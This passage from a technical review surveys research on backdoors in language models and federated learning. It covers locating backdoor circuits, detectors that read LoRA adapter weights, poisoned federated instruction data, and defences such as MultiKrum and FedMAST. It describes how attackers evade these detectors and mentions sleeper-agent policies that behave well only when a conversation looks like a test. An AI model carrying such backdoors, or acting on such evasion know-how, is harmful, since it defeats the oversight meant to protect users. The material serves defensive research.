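| Backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B: neurons removed | Attack success | Qwen3-8B: neurons removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal after a phrase | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Jailbreak after the letters "cf" | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
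| Wrong label for text in a poetic style | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% |

Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Performance sometimes fell further on clean inputs from the data used to plant the backdoor. In Qwen3 with the jailbreak backdoor, the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 92.9% to 82.5%.

Yu and colleagues also removed only attention heads from Llama-3.1 with the refusal backdoor. Removing 3.6% of them cut attack success to 14.4%, a much larger drop than in the refusal experiments above. The models and triggers differ, but choosing heads jointly may help when several of them can carry the same signal.

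Attack success needs to be measured alongside ordinary ability, because a method can remove a backdoor by destroying most of the model's abilities. This happened in a variant without the step that keeps the switches strictly on or off during training. It removed 0.10% of neurons and reduced attack success to zero, but the model no longer solved any of the test's maths problems and scored 25.9% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

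Breaking a backdoor also takes fewer neurons than running it. For the refusal backdoor, the smallest working circuit the method found contained about 1.7% of neurons in Llama-3.1 and 6.8% in Qwen3. Yu and colleagues describe these circuits as separate from the model's normal abilities, but they report an overlap with the cleaned model about as large as the circuits themselves, so nearly all the circuits' neurons also remain in the cleaned model.

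Ordinary behavior can also depend on a small part of a model. The same method showed that Llama-3.1's ordinary refusals of harmful requests depend on 3.0% of heads and 0.8% of neurons. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0.8% to 96.9%. A server's operator who found a small, influential circuit would therefore still need to know what the circuit does.

These experiments locate the heads and neurons that a backdoor uses, which may not be the ones the attacker changed. A backdoor can pass through a head whose weights the attacker never changed, because it uses the base model's existing mechanisms. Finding these heads and neurons also required the trigger, as did finding the prominent channels in image networks.

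### Triggers that depend on context

The poetry experiment shows that researchers can localise at least some backdoors that have no fixed trigger word. Every poem is different, so the model has to recognise a style. The result was weaker than for the two fixed triggers in Llama-3.1, but not in Qwen3.

A trigger can also be a property of the whole input. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack that activates once a text exceeds a certain length. A method that estimates each token's influence on the answer highlighted the string "cf" when that was the trigger, and a region around and after the length limit when length was the trigger. The paper treats these results as a guide for further experiments rather than as causal evidence. The method identifies influential parts of the input, not of the model.

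A model could also have a more complicated concealed policy, such as behaving well whenever a conversation looks like a test and pursuing another goal otherwise. No single phrase would separate the two situations, and the harmful behaviour could take many forms. The refusal experiments take the phrase "Current year: 2024" from research on such sleeper agents, but use it as a fixed trigger with a fixed answer. According to the LessWrong post, its backdoored model also reacts to inputs related in meaning to the phrase, so even this backdoor doesn't depend on the exact words. Neither *Backdoor Attribution* nor *SafeSeek* tests a policy that depends on the model's judgement of its situation, so their results can't show that such a policy would be equally concentrated.

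### What an adapter contains

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the change:

ΔW = B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together, A and B have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. In federated learning, clients need to send only A and B.

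Any such product is a sum of at most 16 simple parts. Each part measures how strongly the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output direction. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the strengths of these parts, from largest to smallest. A common measure of concentration is

C = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

An adapter's concentration is its largest singular value divided by the sum of all its singular values, so it is 0.8 for values of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for values of 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might need only one strong direction, whereas ordinary training usually has to improve many different answers. Several detectors are based on this reasoning.

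A low-rank change differs from a sparse one, in which few weights change. A rank-1 product can change all 16.8 million weights of W, while a change to only the 4,096 weights on its diagonal, 0.02% of the total, can have the full rank of 4,096.

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce sparse or low-rank updates. A clean LoRA adapter is low-rank by design. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes to a full model, and that these changes have nearly full rank. They suspect that the changes are sparse because the model trains on text close to what it already produces. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar sparsity across seven reinforcement-learning algorithms. A server that treated sparse or low-rank updates as suspicious would therefore flag many honest clients.

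### Detecting a backdoor from an adapter's weights

People often download adapters that strangers have published, so a detector that doesn't need to run the model or guess the trigger would be useful. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, inspect one layer, the 21st. An attention block has four weight matrices, called projections, and the detector computes five statistics for each projection's ΔW:

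- the largest singular value,
- the overall size of the change,
- the concentration C,
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate,
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme.

This gives 20 numbers for each adapter. A logistic regression learns to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones using a weighted sum of these numbers.

They tested the detector on adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then used it to classify another 50 of each. It made no mistakes, even though only 1% to 5% of the attackers' training data was poisoned. But 50 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false positive rate of almost 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms among 10,000 clean adapters.

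The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the training adapters, the letters "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the result shows that the detector recognises new examples of attacks it was trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

The most informative statistic was concentration in Qwen2.5, kurtosis in Llama-3.2 and entropy in Gemma-2, while the overall size of the change was the least informative in all three. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of the size of B · A perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in its own collection. A statistic that works perfectly on one set of adapters may therefore reflect how that set was trained rather than a general property of backdoors.

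### Attacks that the detector has not seen

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training detectors on one kind of attack and applying them to others. It used a public collection of 13,300 adapters that came with an earlier detector, PEFTGuard. PEFTGuard feeds the full changes to the attention query and value matrices into a neural network. Z-PEFT instead computes 16 statistics for each attention head in every layer, mostly from the singular values, and gives them to a logistic regression.

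They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each cell shows Z-PEFT first and PEFTGuard second, for Llama-2-7B adapters trained to classify news:

| Attack in training | Tested on inserted sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
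|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.72 |
| Rare words | 0.90, 0.85 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.80 |
| Sentence structure | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.60, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.96, 0.85 |
| Writing style | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.87, 0.66 | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Both detectors were nearly perfect on the attack they had trained on. Over the 12 combinations with an unseen attack, the average AUROC was 0.87 for Z-PEFT and 0.82 for PEFTGuard. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch about half of the backdoored adapters while flagging 5% of the clean ones.

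The single-layer detector, which was perfect on another collection, did much worse on this one, with values between 0.37 and 0.64, close to guessing. It did badly even on attacks from its own training set, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain the failure. The setup also differed. Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version with five statistics in total instead of 20, and the collection includes only two of the four projections that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used.

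To report accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues also set the decision threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real defender wouldn't know. AUROC needs no threshold, so it avoids this problem but also doesn't give the false positive rate that a user would face.

A federated server would find updates easier to compare than someone screening downloads would, because all its clients share a base model, a rank and a starting adapter. But each update reflects only one round of training. Also, if the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, the product of the averages isn't the average of the products. For example, if each matrix is a single number, and one client sends A = B = 1 and another sends A = B = 3, their products are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. But the averaged factors are both 2, and their product is 4. The shared adapter also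 contains products of one client's B with another's A, which the server would miss if it inspected only each client's own product.

### Poisoned data on honest clients

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, study federated instruction tuning, in which organisations jointly train a language model on requests and answers and exchange only LoRA adapters. In their experiments, all the clients are honest, but an outsider has slipped poisoned examples into the data they collect, for example through a crowdsourcing platform. The model learns to add a malicious link to its answer when a trigger appears.

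In the main tests, 10% of the data on each of 25 clients is poisoned. This defeats most defences that look for unusual clients, because every update contains some of the backdoor. On one question-answering data set with rare-word triggers, attack success was above 99% without a defence, and also with Krum, with the median of the updates and with FreqFed, a defence designed for malicious clients. The same defences worked in a few cases. When the trigger on that data set was a biblical writing style, they cut attack success from 99% to about 20% or less.

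ProtegoFed inspects training examples instead of clients' updates. Before training begins, each client computes each example's gradient for one small matrix, the B matrix of the value projection in the last layer. With a rank of 4, this matrix has 16,384 entries in a 7-billion-parameter model. The client converts each gradient to frequency form, reduces it to two numbers and groups the examples by similarity. It assumes that the largest group is clean and sends that group's average gradient, in frequency form, to the server.

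Some clients may hold so much poisoned data that their largest group is the wrong one. The server therefore groups the clients' averages and sends the average of the largest group to every client. Each client adds this average to its data as an extra point, groups the examples again and keeps only the group that contains this point.

The method reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations of four data sets and four triggers, and found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. Attack success was also zero in nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When no data was poisoned, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point. However, it can discard many clean examples; in the smallest model, nearly half of the examples it removed were clean.

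Zhao and colleagues also compared different matrices in a model with 32 layers:

| Matrix inspected | Entries | Poisoned examples found | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, B | 16,384 | 100% | 0% |
| Last layer, A | 16,384 | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Middle layer, B | 16,384 | 82.2% | 0% |
| First layer, B | 16,384 | 28.0% | 58.4% |
| Input embeddings | 131 million | 53.9% | 6.0% |
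| Output layer | 131 million | 76.3% | 0% |

This is direct evidence that a small, well-chosen part of a language model can be more useful than a much larger part. It also shows that a backdoor can fail even when some poisoned data remains. About 2% of the examples left after the middle-layer check were poisoned, which is roughly the rate at which Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor begins to appear.

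They attribute the poor result for A to its random starting values. A simpler explanation is that LoRA sets B to zero at the start. The gradient for A is a product that includes B, so before training it is zero for every example, which would leave nothing to group.

The role of frequencies is also less clear than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They convert gradients to frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which preserves all distances and angles between gradients. If a client keeps every coefficient, as they describe, grouping by similarity should work equally well on the original gradients, so the useful signal seems to be in the gradients themselves.

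These results don't show that the last layer's B matrix can expose a malicious client. Each client runs the check on its own data, so a malicious one could skip it and train on the poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate defence on the server.

The method also needs clients with mostly clean data to form the largest group, though not necessarily a majority. In one test, two attackers each dominated the data of 30% of the clients, and the other 40% had mostly clean data. The method still found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the server's correction. If one attacker had poisoned all of the affected clients in the same way, they would probably have formed the largest group, and the server would have steered the clean clients towards them.

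## When inspecting part of a model misses the attacker

ProtegoFed can fail when clients with similarly poisoned data form the largest group. Methods that inspect only part of each update can fail in the same way. They can also fail if the server inspects parameters that the backdoor doesn't use, or parameters in which honest clients differ more from one another than from the attacker.

### Looking in the wrong place

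Always inspecting the same layer assumes that every attack leaves a trace there. The layer swaps contradict this, since the final weights of ResNet-18 were critical when the trigger was any of three fixed patterns but not when it was a photo filter. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the network's structure, its training data and the type of trigger all affect which layers are critical. The server's operator knows the structure and could run the swap test, but would have to guess the trigger.

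A non-critical layer can still reveal an attacker, as the output biases do, but only until the attacker learns to leave it unchanged.

Some triggers need little change to any layer. In IBA, an attack in Dao and colleagues' benchmark BackFed, a second network learns to generate triggers that resemble features of the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, up to 60% of triggered pictures fooled the shared model before any malicious client had poisoned it. That share of the attack's success leaves nothing in the parameters for a server to find. The attack later reached 100% success against all six detectors in the benchmark, including one that rejected 82% of the malicious updates. Even if a detector had rejected every malicious update, much of the attack would probably still have worked.

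### Attackers who look more typical than honest clients

In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, one of the ten updates in each round was malicious, and MultiKrum kept the four most central. When the attacker used ordinary poisoned training on ResNet-18 and all clients had similar data, MultiKrum accepted no malicious updates, and the attack success rate averaged about 3%.

Against the attack confined to critical layers, MultiKrum accepted 94% of the malicious updates but only 34% of the honest ones, and attack success was 95%. If the malicious updates had been indistinguishable from the rest, MultiKrum would have accepted 40% of them. The malicious updates were therefore more typical than most honest ones, and MultiKrum raised their share of the average from a tenth to almost a quarter. FLAME also accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones, at 99% and 59%.

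Changing only a small share of the weights doesn't by itself hide an attack. Zhuang and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' subnet replacement attack, which altered about 3% of the parameters. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time under plain averaging, but only 2.6% of the time under the MultiKrum defense and 4.4% under FLAME, another defense.

With non-IID data, even a fairly simple attacker can look typical. Dao and colleagues gave an attacker control of ten of 100 clients and sampled ten clients at random in each round. In rounds with at least one malicious client, about 15% of the sampled clients are malicious on average, so a server that rejected clients at random would be right about 15% of the time. When the attacker used a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, only 4.1% of the clients that FLAME rejected were malicious, and FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious clients. For DeepSight,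 the figures were 6.7% and 10.4%. Both defences did worse than random rejection, presumably because honest clients with unusual data were further from the group than the malicious clients were.

Inspecting fewer layers could make this worse. The softmax calculation suggests that updates from honest clients with different label mixes differ strongly in the output layer, but direct measurements of how much honest updates vary in each layer seem to be lacking. An experimenter could get them by training only honest clients on non-IID data and recording how far apart their updates are in each layer, relative to how much that layer usually changes.

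### Checking every layer separately

A server that doesn't know which layer to inspect could inspect them all. Zhuang and colleagues tested this with a version of MultiKrum that selects clients separately for each layer, so the server can accept a client's first layer and reject its last.

The attack confined to critical layers still worked:

| Data and network | Attack success, whole-update MultiKrum | Attack success, layer-by-layer MultiKrum |
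|---|---|---|
| Similar clients, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Similar clients, VGG-19 | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Non-IID clients, ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 52.4% |
| Non-IID clients, VGG-19 | 75.9% | 64.3% |

Checking each layer helped in three of the four cases, but the backdoor worked more than half the time in every case. The lower figures for non-IID clients are partly due to a weaker attack, which succeeded 89.1% of the time on ResNet-18 and 83.6% on VGG-19 under plain averaging. The weaker attack doesn't explain most of the drop to 52.4%.

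In ResNet-18 with similar clients, the attacker's final weight tensor was a clear outlier, but its critical convolutional layers barely differed from those of honest clients. The server could reject the attacker's final layer and still average its convolutional layers into the shared model. Losing the final layer might not have stopped the attack, since it still worked after 60% of its critical layers were randomly removed.

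A rule that inspected only the final layer could have caught this attacker, because the attacker happened to use that layer, but it might have missed the photo filter. The attacker would have been hard to find by inspecting only the convolutional layers, even though those layers carried the backdoor.

The test is stronger evidence against discarding individual suspicious layers than against searching all layers for suspicious clients. A server that rejected a client's whole update whenever any layer stood out would probably have caught this attacker. But searching 62 tensors multiplies the false alarms, as the earlier calculation showed, and the attacker could respond by leaving the final layer clean.

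The layer-by-layer rule may also have been too lenient. The study's other MultiKrum tests assume two attackers. Under that assumption, the layer-by-layer rule would drop two of the ten versions of each layer, whereas the whole-update rule dropped six of the ten updates. A stricter rule would remove more malicious layers, but also more honest ones.

In *Eliminate Distance Differences Induced by Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an attack on selected layers that greatly weakens existing defences, which is further evidence that layer distances can become uninformative.

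### Too many attackers in one round

Rules based on majorities or percentiles rely on attackers being a small minority in every round. A server that samples clients at random can't guarantee this. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, about 6% of rounds, or 12 in 200, will contain at least three attackers. If the server rejects only two clients per round, it must accept at least one attacker in each of those rounds.

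If 30 of the 100 clients are malicious, they outnumber the honest clients in about 4% of rounds, or eight out of 200. In those rounds, FLAME could accept the attackers and reject the honest clients. Percentile rules can fail even without a malicious majority, as the bias rule did when 30% of the clients were malicious.

A server that repeatedly misses one attacker can end up almost as badly off as one that misses several. In one experiment by Lian and colleagues, a single attacker sent four enlarged updates in different rounds. Its success rate was within 6.1 percentage points of the rate achieved by four attackers who each sent one enlarged update.

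Attackers can also exploit a rule that favors similar updates, such as Krum. When Dao and colleagues spread a fixed-pattern attack over many rounds on CIFAR-10, Krum held the attack's success rate to 5.1%. When all the attackers joined a single round and enlarged their updates, the rate was 75.8%. Their updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum tended to choose one of them. Limiting the length of each update reduced the success rate of the same attack to 0%.

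MultiKrum was the best detector in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests. Against the fixed pattern, it caught 83% of attackers, and 83% of the clients it rejected were malicious. The two figures are equal because the server rejected exactly as many clients as there were attackers in each round. Dao and colleagues gave it that number, which a real server wouldn't know.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

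One reply to these failures is that an attacker who hides one sign of an attack will reveal another. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, base a defence called FedMAST on this idea. For each update, the server computes 22 features, such as its length, its direction, the share of the change in the output layer and the shape of the changes in late convolutional layers. It rescales each feature x by how much clients differ in that round:

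z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a client's value and the median. For normally distributed values, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

The server makes three checks with these values. It looks for unusual groups of features in the current round, looks for unusual values in four chosen pairs, and compares the update with those it accepted earlier. It flags a client that fails at least two of the checks.

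The score for a pair of features a and b is

√(z_a² + z_b²)

One pair combines the update's distance from past updates with the size of its changes in the last convolutional stage. An attacker might keep the distance low by concentrating its changes in those layers, but this would make the changes there larger. If the values are 1 and 4, the score is 4.1. If they are both 2.5, the score is 3.5, so a threshold of 3 would catch the client even though each value is below it.

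The formula only measures how extreme the two values are, although Subramanian and colleagues describe this as testing whether related features remain coherent. A client whose features are both large but in their usual proportion gets the same score as one with an abnormal combination. An attacker who kept both values small would pass.

A separate spectral check uses the singular values of each client's changes to middle and late convolutional layers over several rounds. It flags clients whose changes are persistently less concentrated in one direction than usual. The adapter detectors described earlier were based on the opposite expectation, that backdoors produce more concentrated changes, so either pattern may depend on the attack and the network.

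Finally, when a round looks suspicious, the server takes the median of each parameter across the accepted clients instead of the average. This limits the damage from attackers it has missed.

### Which checks caught which attacks

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST with 100 clients on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.9), sampling ten clients in each of 200 rounds. Attack success averaged 1.51% over six attacks. The table shows the share of malicious updates that exceeded each check's threshold and the share of honest updates that the server rejected. The last attack listed is the adaptive one described below.

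| Attack | Current round | Paired features | History | Spectral | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and scale | 86.5% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 74.5% | 10.4% |
| Backdoor-critical layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.0% | 15.4% |
| Layer-wise alignment | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 89.0% | 23.8% |
| Split trigger | 95.6% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 34.6% | 4.2% |
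| 3DFed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 51.5% | 14.7% |

Layer-wise alignment, which keeps each layer's changes close to an honest direction, evaded the first three checks almost completely. The spectral check caught most instances of it but missed every instance of 3DFed, a coordinated attack that the other three always caught. These results are good evidence for combining different measurements. However, the first three checks use the same 22 features and caught or missed nearly the same attacks, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests.

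The median step also seems to provide much of FedMAST's protection. Without the spectral check, FedMAST caught 29.6% of the malicious updates in the layer-wise alignment attack, yet attack success rose only to 24.1%. FLAME accepted a smaller share of malicious updates, about half, but attack success was 94.7%. FedMAST's server used the median in 98% of the rounds that this attack targeted.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the effect of removing the paired features against only one attack, constrain and scale. Without those features, the share of attackers caught fell from 99% to 92%, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 1.8%. The link between features that is supposed to trap a careful attacker therefore made little difference in that test.

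### An adaptive attack by the defence's own designers

Subramanian and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves, extending Zhuang and colleagues' attack on critical layers to try to limit the signs that FedMAST checks for. They report an attack success rate of 1.53% against FedMAST over the full run, compared with 99.53% against AlignIns and 32.84% against FLAME.

These figures can't all be averages over 200 rounds. The attack began in round 30, so even a perfect attack would have averaged only about 86% over the whole run. Over the last 100 rounds, the averages were 0.95% for FedMAST, 98.7% for AlignIns and 26.2% for FLAME, so the ranking doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

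A more serious limitation is that the attack was easy to detect. The simplest check, which compares clients in the current round without pairing features, flagged every malicious update. The test therefore can't show whether paired features would expose an attacker who suppressed the other signs.

The malicious clients may also have stood out because of their learning rate. In the test of the original critical-layer attack, they trained at a rate of 0.1, while honest clients used 0.003 to 0.005. If the adaptive attack kept this setting, FedMAST may partly have detected the higher rate, which an attacker could lower to be closer to that of honest clients.

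The simulated attacker did not see the current round's honest updates or the server's thresholds and history. Subramanian and colleagues leave two stronger attackers to future work, one that optimises directly against the spectral history and one that returns under new identities.

More attackers also weakened the defence. In another test of layer-wise alignment, attack success was about 1.2% with two attackers among ten clients and 8.2% with five. In the last round of the five-attacker run, it was 14.3%.

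### The honest clients that FedMAST rejects

FedMAST wrongly rejects a few honest clients far more often than the rest. Over the six main experiments, the server rejected updates from five honest clients 69.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In a test with more uneven data (α = 0.3), it rejected 83% of the updates from the five most affected clients. Their label mixes were about as uneven as everyone else's, so something else in their data or training made their updates resemble an attack, and correcting for class imbalance might not help them.

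This loss barely shows in the accuracy figures. FedMAST averaged 94.8% accuracy in the main experiments, although the server rejected up to 24% of honest updates. That accuracy is surprisingly high for a network with 0.27 million parameters. Dao and colleagues' ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many, reached 74% on the same data set after 2,000 rounds without an attack, so the two studies' results are hard to compare directly.

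FedMAST also gives up most of the benefits of partial inspection. The server needs every client's complete update and a stable identity for each client. In the main experiments, it started with a record of 50 rounds without attackers. In a test without this record, it accepted the attackers in the first two rounds, when attack success was about 20%, and then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. The extra computation added only 9% to the running time.

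### Results from other research groups

A defence often performs worse when other researchers test it. DeepSight's near-perfect results came from tests on word suggestion and network traffic. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a fixed pattern still worked against DeepSight 68.2% of the time. In rounds without attackers, DeepSight rejected 25.6% of clients.

The change of task could explain much of this. On handwritten characters sorted by writer, DeepSight caught 93.7% of the attackers who used a fixed pattern, compared with 10.4% on CIFAR-10. MultiKrum caught 26.3% on handwriting and 83% on CIFAR-10. A ranking of defences based on one data set therefore may not hold on another.

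The BackFed benchmark and Lian and colleagues both tested MultiKrum, FLAME and clipping. Both used ResNet-18 on non-IID CIFAR-10 data (α = 0.5) and sampled ten of 100 clients per round. The table shows attack success:

| Defence | Full trigger, Dao and colleagues | Full trigger, Lian and colleagues | Split trigger, Dao and colleagues | Split trigger, Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 12.2% | 9.4% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
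| FLAME | 84.2% | 27.7% | 49.6% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 71.5% | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The studies agree about MultiKrum but not about the other two. Dao and colleagues used ten attackers who poisoned 31% of each training batch, while Lian and colleagues used four who poisoned 8% but trained for longer. Lian and colleagues also added noise after clipping. Because several settings differed, the table can't show which mattered.

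In Dao and colleagues' experiment, the full trigger worked 58.2% of the time without any defence, so the attack did better when the server used FLAME. This can happen if a defence rejects more honest clients than attackers. FLAME did much better in Abacha and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because the attackers there did extra training.

AlignIns's designers similarly reported better results than Subramanian and colleagues, who measured attack success rates of 90% to 100% against it for four attacks on non-IID data. Subramanian and colleagues had an interest in their own defence looking better, and FedMAST's results also come from its designers. Neither Dao and colleagues nor Lian and colleagues tested the bias rule of Wilkerson and colleagues, the method that inspects the fewest parameters.

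### What a fair test would include

A fair test of partial inspection needs several triggers and network architectures, including cases in which the inspected layer isn't critical. A photo-filter trigger in ResNet-18 would usefully test a rule based on the final layer. If the attackers split the trigger, the experimenter should also measure each piece separately, because a defence might stop the full trigger but not a piece of it. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that use a standard split-trigger attack as a baseline, and none reported separate measurements for the pieces.

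The clients should have non-IID data, preferably at several levels of severity, and the server should sample attackers at random. Eight of those 15 papers don't report whether the attackers were sampled or forced into every round. In at least one test, malicious clients should also use the same learning rate and number of passes as honest ones. Otherwise a detector may succeed by relying on differences in these settings.

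Tests should include rounds with no attackers. When ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, a third of rounds contain no attackers by chance. Dao and colleagues found that in such rounds FLAME rejected 39.3% of clients and a detector called BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1%. These rounds are especially important for testing a server that must reject someone in every round or is told the true number of attackers by the experimenter.

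Experimenters should report false positive rates for individual clients as well as the average, since the server may repeatedly reject updates from the same few clients. They should also report how many malicious updates the server accepted, so that readers can distinguish detection from the effects of clipping or taking a median. To show that the choice of parameters matters, they could run the same rule on the whole update and on a random subset the same size as the inspected one.

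Evaluations should report attack success over time as well as its average. With the robust learning rate as the defense, attack success for the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but it had reached 100% at some point in the run.

The hardest part is testing against an attacker who knows which parameters the server inspects. The attacker should be free to imitate honest clients in those parameters and place the backdoor elsewhere. Ideally, someone other than the defence's designers would build the attack and spend as much effort tuning it as the designers spent on the defence. The experimenter should then report whether the inspected values resembled those of honest clients, because catching an attacker who failed to hide is little evidence that the defence would catch one who succeeds.
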